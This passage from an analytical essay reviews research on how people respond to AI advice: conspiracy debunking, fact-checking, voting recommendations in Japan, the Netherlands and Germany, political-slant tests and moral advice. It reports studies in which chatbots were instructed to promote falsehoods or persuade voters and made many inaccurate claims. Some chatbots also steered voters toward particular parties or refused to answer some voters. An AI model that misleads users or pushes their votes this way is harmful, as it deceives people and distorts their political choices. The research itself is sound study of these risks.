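Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits the film-trivia experiments, where people took AI advice less often once a wrong answer cost them money. But the same pattern would appear if people simply don't want to look like conspiracy theorists. In that case, people would favor respectable opinions whether or not they were true, and true conspiracy theories would be at a disadvantage too. The sample included too few true theories for the experiment to separate these explanations.

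### Checkable is not the same as checked

A question is checkable if some procedure would expose a wrong answer, but a user may not run that procedure, and in these conversations there was little time to. In the first three experiments, the chatbot made about twelve concrete, checkable claims about the theory in a little over five minutes. Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". They infer this from how far beliefs moved in both directions, and do not report how many participants looked anything up.

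A simple formula shows how much checking it would take to protect a user. Suppose a share *e* of a chatbot's claims are false, the user checks a share *c* of them, and a check exposes a false claim with probability *d*. If the user accepts everything that survives, then

$$\text{share of claims that are false and accepted} = e \times (1 - c \times d)$$

When GPT-4o was promoting conspiracy theories, the instruction to be accurate reduced *e* from 22.8% to 5.9%. A user would have to catch about 74% of the false claims (1 − 5.9/22.8) to get the same protection by checking. Someone who checked half of all claims without error would still accept about twice as many false ones as someone who checked nothing but used the chatbot instructed to be accurate.

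Making a check easy helps only the people who use it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people used a health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the answer, and some had to click one to continue. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, but that can't explain why trust fell among those who had to click.

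In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the chatbot argued for or against the conspiracy theory. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, which suggests that experience with AI makes people somewhat more cautious. Political identity made no reliable difference.

A user who defers to a chatbot on a checkable question can therefore depend almost entirely on other people for safety. In these experiments, those people were whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions, the company that trained it to follow or refuse them, and the researchers who arranged a correction. The participants could not see the instructions, and their impressions of the chatbot did not help them tell whether it was lying. These protections are possible when a question is checkable, because researchers could measure how often each model lied and a developer could use the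 same measurement to train a better one, but they protect users only if someone does this work.

### The case that people follow evidence

Some researchers would draw the more hopeful conclusion that people respond to evidence and aren't gullible, and that a chatbot can mislead them only by supplying something that looks like evidence. If so, the remedy is an accurate chatbot, and people are right to be influenced by one.

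Several results support this. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations in which an AI system fact-checked those claims lowered people's confidence in them by more than a simple statement that the claims were incorrect. If people had merely been deferring to a verdict, the statement should have worked as well as the conversation. The strongest deniers changed most, although their confidence also had the most room to fall. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) likewise found that conversations reduced beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. According to a study that Costello and colleagues cite, debunking works even when people think the AI is human, so blind faith in machines can't be the whole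 explanation.

The truth-constrained experiment also fits. When the chatbot had to stick to the facts, it became less effective at promoting false theories but debunked them just as well, because good evidence is easier to find for true conclusions.

The two readings are compatible on most points. People seem to weigh what a chatbot tells them, but they mostly accept its factual claims and reason from them. Someone who reasons well from invented facts will reach a false conclusion while appearing to have thought it through. The hopeful reading is therefore right about accurate chatbots, but it doesn't give users a way to tell whether a chatbot is accurate.

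People also respond to evidence differently. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults evaluate climate claims with ChatGPT and found that how credible they judged the claims and answers depended most on differences between participants. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings. However, people who find a source less credible may still be influenced by it.

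### AI fact-checks across party lines

People more often ask a chatbot whether a headline or a post is true than argue with it about a conspiracy theory. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured how accurate such answers are and whether people accept them from a chatbot on the other political side. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, fact-checked them with a chatbot, and rated them again. One chatbot drew on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News, and each had instructions to reflect its side's views.

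The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88–91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80–91%, depending on the experiment and whether the headline was true. Participants generally followed both. A chatbot's politics didn't affect how much it lowered trust in false headlines, but trust in true headlines rose slightly less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the participant's politics. But when given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

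People also followed the chatbots when they were wrong. These are the average changes in trust in the first experiment:

| | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headline | −0.78 | +0.45 |

A mistaken verdict lowered trust in a true headline (by 0.96) about as much as a correct one raised it (by 0.93). People resisted more when the chatbot vouched for a false headline, so they were not following it blindly. If these averages held at any level of accuracy, and the chatbot always gave a verdict, it would increase trust in true headlines as long as it was right more than about 51% of the time (0.96/(0.93 + 0.96)). Almost all the benefit of a good chatbot therefore comes from its accuracy, and very little from users rejecting its mistakes.

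This experiment probably overstated how accurate chatbots are. All the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the chatbots had to cite such sites where possible, so they could often look up the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims and concluded that even reasoning and web search don't make them reliable without selected evidence. Ordinary chatbots did better in a smaller test of foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. People see those summaries without asking for them and may have less reason to check them.

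Acceptance across party lines is also easily weakened. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT corrected the misconception less effectively when participants had first read a short message calling it biased against their side. A politician can use the same tactic to get supporters to ignore a correction, whether or not the accusation is true.

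Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes for Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to misleading posts, and compared them with human notes using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters favoured them by a similar margin. For right-leaning raters, the advantage works out to only about 0.01. The ratings measured how helpful people found the notes, and the study did not score them for accuracy.

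Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared AI answers with professional judgments. They counted 1.67 million requests on X in 2025 for fact-checks from two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 people, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But people's responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

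On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The posts that users ask about are evidently much harder to classify than the claim that aircraft spray mind-control chemicals, and an AI system's score on them depends heavily on which fact-checker grades it.

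## AI advice on how to vote

A fact-check deals with one claim at a time, but voters have to combine many claims with their own priorities. Two accounts from 2026 disagree about whether AI systems are good at helping them do this.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a favourable account of using AI advice to vote in *Use AI This Election* (2026). Before California's June primary, he told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housing built and was wary of government overreach, and named three favourite political writers. For each race, he asked who the candidates were, who had endorsed them, how they differed, and what Claude would advise. For the state's schools chief, Claude recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law funding phonics lessons, a cause that one of the three writers champions. Alexander voted for someone else, though Muratsuchi was his close second choice,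 and he thought Claude's answer was better than any voter guide he had seen.

Alexander graded Claude's advice on ten difficult races. He gave it an A when it named the candidate he eventually voted for, a B when it named his second choice, and a C when he disagreed with the pick but understood it. Claude got five As, three Bs and two Cs. These grades measure agreement, not accuracy. Alexander read the advice before voting, so an A could mean either that Claude had found the right candidate for him or that it had persuaded him.

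Some of the misses came from how little Claude knew about him. It treated him almost as a single-issue voter on housing, because housing was most of what he had mentioned. When he asked it to forget his politics and just recommend someone, it changed four of its picks, and he preferred three of the new ones.

### Eleven hundred invented voters in Japan

Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall reached the opposite conclusion after testing chatbots during Japan's snap election in February 2026. Hall's essay about the results is titled *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026).

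For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented 1,100 voters, covering every combination of two genders, 11 regions, town or country, and 25 political positions (a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each of 12 issues, plus no opinion at all). They presented each voter to five AI set-ups and asked in Japanese which of 11 parties to vote for. They queried most of the set-ups on each of the last seven days of the campaign, making 36,300 queries in total.

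The invented voters' opinions affected the recommendations far more than their personal details did, as they should with a voting adviser. Stating an opinion could change the chance of a given recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and other personal details changed it by 0.5 to 7. But on many issues, the left-leaning opinion led every set-up to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of lower-house seats. The table shows how many percentage points each of four left-leaning opinions added to the chance of that recommendation, compared with giving no opinion.

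| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Cooperate with China | 0 | +60 | +42 | 0 |
| Cut the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |

The China row contains a mistake that anyone can check. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communist Party said it was neither for nor against closer relations with China, while two other parties were in favour. So, at least by the parties' own answers, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were sending these voters to the wrong party.

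The constitution row is harder to call a mistake. Other parties also want to keep the constitution as it is, and on every issue where the Communists leaned left, at least one other party took the same position. A voter who cares only about the constitution therefore gets an acceptable match. But a hundred such voters all get the same match, whereas a fair way of breaking ties would spread them across the parties that share their position. None of them could notice this from their own conversation, because seeing the pattern required comparing thousands of answers.

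Miyazaki and Hall blame uneven access to news sources. The Communist Party runs a free website with a daily newspaper that looks like any other, and the models that gave links cited it more than most other sites. Japan's big newspapers have put up technical barriers to AI systems. Uneven access probably explains part of the pattern, but the paper's results suggest it isn't the main cause. Grok, searching the web, relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers and still had some of the largest swings towards the Communists. When the researchers switched web search off a month later, the swing shrank a lot for two of the older models but hardly changed for the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models may have picked up the same material in training, or they may simply associate left-wing opinions in Japan with the Communist Party because of its name.

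Hall also argues that companies have trained their models so hard to avoid charges of bias that the models repeat what candidates say without evaluating it. When he asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida, it reported that a candidate cared about affordability, but did not check the candidate's voting record or whether economists had assessed the proposals. Unlike the party test, this example comes from a single conversation.

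Claude did well for Alexander, but in the Japanese follow-up, a left-leaning opinion raised Claude's chance of recommending the Communists by 43 percentage points. A better model therefore doesn't fully explain why the two verdicts differ. Alexander wrote a paragraph about himself, asked for Claude's reasoning, and overruled Claude when he disagreed. The invented voters in the Japanese research gave at most one opinion and asked for a party's name on the first line.

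### The same two parties in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority had found a similar concentration of advice before the general election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters to parties. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%.

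Parliament had 15 parties, so matching each profile to its own party would have put those two first in about 2/15, or 13%, of cases. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, even when a profile matched that party's views exactly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that a model that predicts likely words may pick the big party at the right end of the spectrum because it "seems like a safe choice".

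At the municipal elections the following spring, some AI-built voting aids got simpler things wrong. *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a Dutch parliamentary record of a minister's answers, cites press reports of an aid that recommended parties that weren't standing. The creator of another aid, built on Claude, took it offline after local politicians complained. Their complaints were effective because the error could be checked against a list of candidates.

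### Facts, effects and weights

Errors like these are easy to agree on. Other parts of voting advice are not, and it helps to take a recommendation apart.

Alexander also asked Claude about renewing a tax of $48 a year on each property to fund four community colleges. Claude reported that the tax raises about $8 million a year, and that a flooring company with contracts at the colleges had given about half the money behind the Yes campaign. These are factual claims that can be checked against public records. Claude also discussed whether losing the money would push the colleges to manage themselves better. That is a predicted effect, which evidence from other colleges could support or undermine but not settle. The weight given to cheap college places, compared with disciplining a badly run institution, depends on what the voter values. Claude combined all three in a single verdict, "weak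 lean: yes".

Suppose a ballot measure would cap rents, and an adviser scores its effects as +6 for tenants and −4 for housing supply. The advice then depends on

$$\text{total} = w_{\text{tenants}} \times 6 + w_{\text{supply}} \times (-4)$$

where each *w* is the weight on that effect. A positive total means Yes.

| Effect on tenants | Effect on supply | Weights (tenants, supply) | Total | Advice |
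|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −4 | 1, 1 | +2 | Yes |
| +6 | −4 | 1, 2 | −2 | No |
| +6 | −7 | 1, 1 | −1 | No |

With equal weights the advice is Yes. It changes to No if supply counts double, or if the weights stay equal but the estimated damage to supply rises from 4 to 7. An adviser can therefore change the advice through either the estimates or the weights, and a voter who hears only "No" can't tell which of them produced it.

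This matters because people can challenge the estimate and the weight in different ways. Someone who doubts the −7 can look at what happened to building in cities that capped rents. Nobody can show that counting supply double is a miscalculation, but a voter who saw that weight written down might say it doesn't reflect what they care about. At the original estimates, the advice flips once supply counts for more than one and a half times as much as tenants, and many reasonable people would disagree about whether it should.

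The numbers also depend on choices that are easy to miss. Putting tenants' savings and unbuilt homes on the same scale requires a judgment about how they compare. Leaving an effect off the list gives it a weight of zero, and is harder to spot than an explicit zero. Alexander noticed that Claude tended to ignore candidates with no chance of winning, whereas he likes to vote for them when a race doesn't matter much. He had never mentioned this preference, so Claude gave it no weight.

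Hall wants AI advisers to separate factual questions from questions about values. He thinks a model should cite the best research on whether immigration lowers wages, even if the user won't like it. If the question is how to balance liberty against collective welfare, he thinks the model should set out the trade-off and leave the choice to the user. This is good advice, but few voters have already worked out how much each value matters to them. If they don't tell a chatbot their priorities, it has to guess them in order to recommend how to vote.

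### Why opponents cannot agree on a track record

A voter can use the adviser's track record to decide whether to trust the checkable parts of the advice. Whether there could be a similar test for the contested parts depends on an argument in the philosophy of disagreement.

Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer, someone you consider as good a judge as yourself, the same weight as your own. If two equally good judges of a horse race disagree about which horse won, neither should assume that the other got it wrong. An obvious objection is that this would leave people with no convictions. Everyone knows of intelligent, well-informed people who disagree with them about abortion, so it seems everyone should suspend judgment about it.

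Elga's answer uses two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. It runs roughly like this:

1. Ann wants to know how much weight Beth's view of abortion deserves. She can't mark Beth down just for being wrong about abortion, since that is the point in dispute.
2. So she considers how well Beth judges allied questions, such as whether human beings have souls, whether rights are central to ethics, and when doctors may withhold treatment from a dying infant.
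3. Ann and Beth disagree about most of those too.
4. By Ann's lights, then, Beth is usually wrong about this sort of thing, and Ann has no reason to treat her as a peer. Beth can reason in the same way about Ann.

The horse race is different because a photograph of the finish can show who was right, and over many races both judges can build a record that neither disputes.

The argument carries over to AI advisers. Suppose Ann and Beth each test a chatbot on ten related questions before asking it about abortion. Ann might mark nine of its answers right and Beth only two. Neither has made a mistake by her own standards, but Ann now has grounds to defer to the chatbot and Beth has grounds to ignore it, even though they saw the same answers. Alexander's grades depend on the grader's views in the same way. A voter with opposite politics would have given the same ten recommendations mostly Fs.

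One reply is that Ann and Beth share more than the example suggests. Vavova (2014), responding to the argument that widespread moral disagreement should make everyone a moral sceptic, holds that the pressure to doubt yourself depends on common ground. If someone shares most of your moral views, you have independent reasons to think them a good judge, so their disagreement on one issue should worry you. You have no such reasons if they share almost none of your views. Elga's argument is therefore strong for opponents who differ on everything, but weak for the many people who disagree about abortion and agree about cruelty, promises and most of the criminal law.

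People who disagree about abortion can also agree on some tests of an adviser. Both sides can check whether a chatbot invented a court ruling, contradicted itself, or described Beth's position in terms she would accept. Failing these tests gives both sides reason to distrust it, but passing them doesn't justify equal trust from both, because a chatbot could be honest, consistent and fair to opposing views and still weigh the considerations wrongly by one side's standards.

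Elga's argument also leaves Ann in Nguyen's runaway echo chamber if she happens to be wrong about all the allied questions. A chatbot that adapts to its user's stated politics would easily become part of it.

### How far AI can move voters

Alexander asked a system for advice that was meant to suit him. A campaign or company could instead instruct a chatbot to persuade people, and two teams published large experiments on this in 2025.

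In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing the instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the person mattered less. The set-up tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had started out opposed. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

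Telling the model to pack its argument with information persuaded people most, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. With that instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive set-up made roughly 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate, so a typical user heard six or seven false claims. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones, so these results don't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Still, a developer who trains for persuasion and measures nothing else should expect accuracy to fall.

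In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI model that argued for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 presidential election. They did the same with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections in 2025. In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate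 claims.

In terms of the rent example, most of this persuasion seems to work by changing people's estimates. The models gave people a new figure for housing supply more often than a new reason to care about it. That is mildly encouraging because estimates are the part that people can check, but as with the conversations about conspiracy theories, few people check anything while they are talking.

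Both teams instructed their models to take a side, so their results show how AI could influence voters, not how ordinary AI advice affects them. In a 2025 paper by Velez, Green and Sevi, chatbots built to inform did inform young unaligned voters but seldom swayed them.

### Measuring slant

If a few percentage points can decide an election, voters have an interest in knowing whether chatbots lean politically. Researchers test for this in several ways, each of which measures something different.

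One way to measure a model's political slant is to ask the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These judgments matter to a company that wants customers from both parties, but they measure how slanted an answer seems. An accurate answer will seem slanted to people who are used to hearing something else.

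Another way to test a model for political bias is to send it mirrored requests. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue for one party's health policy and a matching request for the other's. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally engaged and well argued. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic made both the grader and Claude Opus 4.1, but it published the prompts and the method, so others can rerun the test with a different grader.

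OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation scored answers to about 500 questions on five faults: giving the model's own political opinions, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any political bias. The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so nearly all the replies had no chance to be biased.

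The Japanese experiment tested for slant by looking at recommendations. Three of the five set-ups recommended the governing conservative party to 41–50% of the invented voters who gave no opinion, so the answers were not uniformly left-wing. Miyazaki and Hall also counted refusals, which can be slanted too. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21% of the voters with a right-leaning opinion, 16% of those with a left-leaning one, and 38% of those who wanted fewer foreign workers.

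A model can pass a test of mirrored prompts and still give poor advice. The test is good at catching a chatbot that writes a more persuasive speech for one party than for the other. But a chatbot that gives three arguments for the rent cap and three against is even-handed whether it puts the damage to supply at 4 or at 7, and those figures lead to different votes. If the evidence strongly favours one figure, giving both equal space is misleading. Pairing left with right also misses parties that are neither. The Dutch Christian Democrats would have gained nothing from a chatbot that was perfectly fair between the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA.

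### A preference for existing policies

Advice can also lean in directions other than left or right. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour whatever policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes their paper.

They wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. Every version came in two forms, one presenting the plan as new and the other as already existing. With six chatbots, that made

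$$24 \times 100 \times 2 \times 6 = 28{,}800$$

answers, which another AI model sorted and one of the researchers spot-checked. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, at a cost of 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot says no. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

On average, the chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, so switching chatbots wouldn't help much. Advice about recipes or home heating showed no clear sign of the same bias.

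Some preference for existing policy is sensible. Changing a rule takes effort, people have made plans around it, and its side effects are better known than those of a replacement. A human adviser might well answer the two turbine questions differently for these reasons. The same reasons are less likely to justify a 36-point gap across dilemmas with identical stated trade-offs.

Unlike most tests of political advice, this method doesn't require anyone to know whether the turbines should pause. The researchers compare the chatbot's answers with each other, and a conservative and an environmentalist can agree that the answers are inconsistent. Any voter can do the same by asking about a ballot measure twice, once as a proposal and once as a law that someone wants to repeal. If the advice changes, it depends partly on the wording, but advice that stays the same could still be wrong.

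### What voters would use instead

If Alexander had no time for research, he would rather trust Claude than vote the party line, copy a newspaper's or campaign group's endorsements, or pick the candidate with the funniest name. Comparing AI advice with these quick methods is fairer than comparing it with the judgment of a perfectly informed citizen, and a study of German voters allows a similar comparison.

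Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's position, from 1 to 11, on taxes and services, immigration, and climate and growth, along with how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. Gemini then named a party. To score the match, the researchers used a formula like those behind voting-advice websites, with party positions from a survey of political scientists:

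$$\text{match} = -\sum_{\text{issues}} \text{importance} \times |\text{voter's position} - \text{party's position}|$$

If a voter is 3 points from a party on an issue of importance 5 and 2 points away on an issue of importance 2, those two issues add −(3 × 5) − (2 × 2) = −19 to the score, where zero is a perfect match.

By this measure, the party Gemini recommended suited just over half the voters better than the one they had voted for. For more than a third it was the same party, and for about 12% it was a worse match. The gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for those most interested. These results are biased in Gemini's favor, because the formula counts only the three issues Gemini had information on. Voters may have based their choice on something else, such as pensions or whom they wanted as chancellor.

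The comparison with the formula is fairer, since both had the same information. Gemini picked the formula's best party for 68% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the formula. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%. If a tenth of German voters followed Gemini instead of the formula, the AfD's vote share would be about one percentage point higher. Atkinson and Saproza can suggest reasons for the difference, such as the AfD's heavy media coverage, but can't establish which reason is right. With the formula, anyone can trace a recommendation back to a party position or a weight and object to it.

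Voting-advice websites also have limits. Their designers choose the 30 or so statements that users respond to, and issues they leave out have no effect on the advice. The sites also mostly reach the people who need them least, who are young, educated and interested in politics. Chatbots may reach others, though perhaps not yet. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

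The case for AI is strongest in small local races, where no such website exists and most voters know nothing about the candidates. But reliable information is also scarcest in these races, and a chatbot is most likely to rely on what candidates say about themselves. Hall expects campaigns to start writing their websites for AI systems to read, and a benchmark, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), already measures how much visibility this could gain them. If campaigns learn to influence a popular chatbot, they could mislead voters in every district at once, whereas a bad newspaper endorsement misleads only that paper's readers.

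The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. That would prevent the bunching but also take away the help that Alexander found useful, and leave uninterested voters following the party line or choosing the funniest name. A narrower option is to let chatbots inform without recommending. Euronews describes Wahl.Chat, a German service that answers questions from party manifestos, attributes each claim to the party that made it, and tells users when a manifesto has no answer. Voters then decide how to weigh the answers. Whoever builds the service still chooses its sources, and parties write manifestos to promote themselves, so this approach doesn't address Hall's complaint that chatbots repeat claims without testing them.

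Some voters use AI for part of the decision and do the rest themselves. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a man who suspected that the AI was telling him what he wanted to hear. He told it to answer as a neutral third party, then went to hear the party leaders speak in the street before deciding.

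## AI advice on moral and personal questions

Voters can check what a chatbot says about a party against the party's manifesto, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner, or whether it was wrong to read a teenager's messages, has nothing similar to check the answer against. The British survey described earlier suggests that people are wary of such advice. Many ask for it anyway, and they ask for verdicts more often than they realise.

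### Asking a chatbot to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal questions by how much of the judgment the user hands over to the model. The paper calls requests oracle-like if they ask the model to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or personal message itself. Each type of oracle-like request has a counterpart that leaves this work to the user.

| Task | Oracle-like request | Counterpart |
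|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Is my friend upset with me? | What are some ways to read this message? |
| Judging behaviour | Was my boss unfair? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I take the job? | What are my options? |
| Expressing yourself | Write an apology for me | Make my apology shorter |

An AI model sorted the messages into nine categories, and its labels matched those of each human annotator a little over 70% of the time. In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging behaviour were oracle-like, meaning that they asked for an answer rather than for options, compared with about 45% of requests about what to do.

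To look for a trend, the researchers asked 52 Americans to run their own chat histories through the same classifier, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question was oracle-like rose by a factor of 1.4 a year, so someone who started at 50% would reach about 58% after one year and 66% after two. The evidence for a general rise is weaker than this suggests, because the 52 were volunteers who already used chatbots for personal matters, oracle-like requests stayed flat as a share of all their messages, and the larger public collection showed no overall increase.

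Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most common type of request. As a group, they thought asking for considerations on a moral question was their second most common use, but it was their second least common. After seeing the results, 19 said they wanted to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody has checked whether they did.

People may ask AI to make decisions that they would not ask another person to make. In a preregistered experiment, 520 Americans discussed a real decision about work or relationships with a partner. The researchers told some that the partner was an AI and others that it was a fellow participant, who was actually an AI playing a person. Oracle-like requests made up 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. But the two partners had different instructions and so gave different replies, which may explain some of the gap. The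 supposed human was also a stranger, and people might be more willing to ask a close friend what to do.

None of this shows over-reliance, because that would require comparing people's trust in the advice with its reliability. If someone leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice, no later event settles whether the advice was right. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how people ask for advice and did not measure what they did with the answers. Researchers could instead judge reliance by people's own standards, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. This doesn't require knowing whether the advice was right, but it measures regret, and someone can depend heavily on bad advice without regretting it.

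### As useful as a professional ethicist

People who are wary of AI advice may change their minds when they read it. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the same letters, and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a style guide.

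In a pilot study, 187 people (online participants, business students, and a small panel of clergy and academics who specialise in ethics) judged the answers without knowing who had written them. On average they found the two sources about equally useful, and when choosing between two answers they picked the AI's 57% of the time. The specialists picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their true preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

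The main study divided 642 people into three groups.

| What people saw | Share who preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice shrinks once people experience its quality. This is probably right, but the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% overstates the effect, because the first group said whom they would want advice from, while the second said which answer was more useful. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want a human adviser. The second and third groups answered the same question, and the label made a difference of about seven points between them.

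The study also measured how useful the advice seemed, which is different from whether it was right. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026). If so, readers liked the advice partly because it resembled what people around them already thought. A model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society would have pleased that society's readers in the same way, even if it defended slavery.

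### Models with a moral outlook

Developers can also give a model a moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other as a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

They measured people's own leanings with 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them, the harm does more good than bad, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten it does too little good to be worth it, so both outlooks reject it. If a person rejects a share *R*₁ of the harms in the first set and *R*₂ in the second, the standard method estimates their utilitarian leaning *U* and deontological leaning *D* as

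$$U = R_2 - R_1 \qquad\qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1 - U}$$

Someone who rejects 40% of the beneficial harms and 90% of the other harms has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The two scores are separate, so a person can score high on both.

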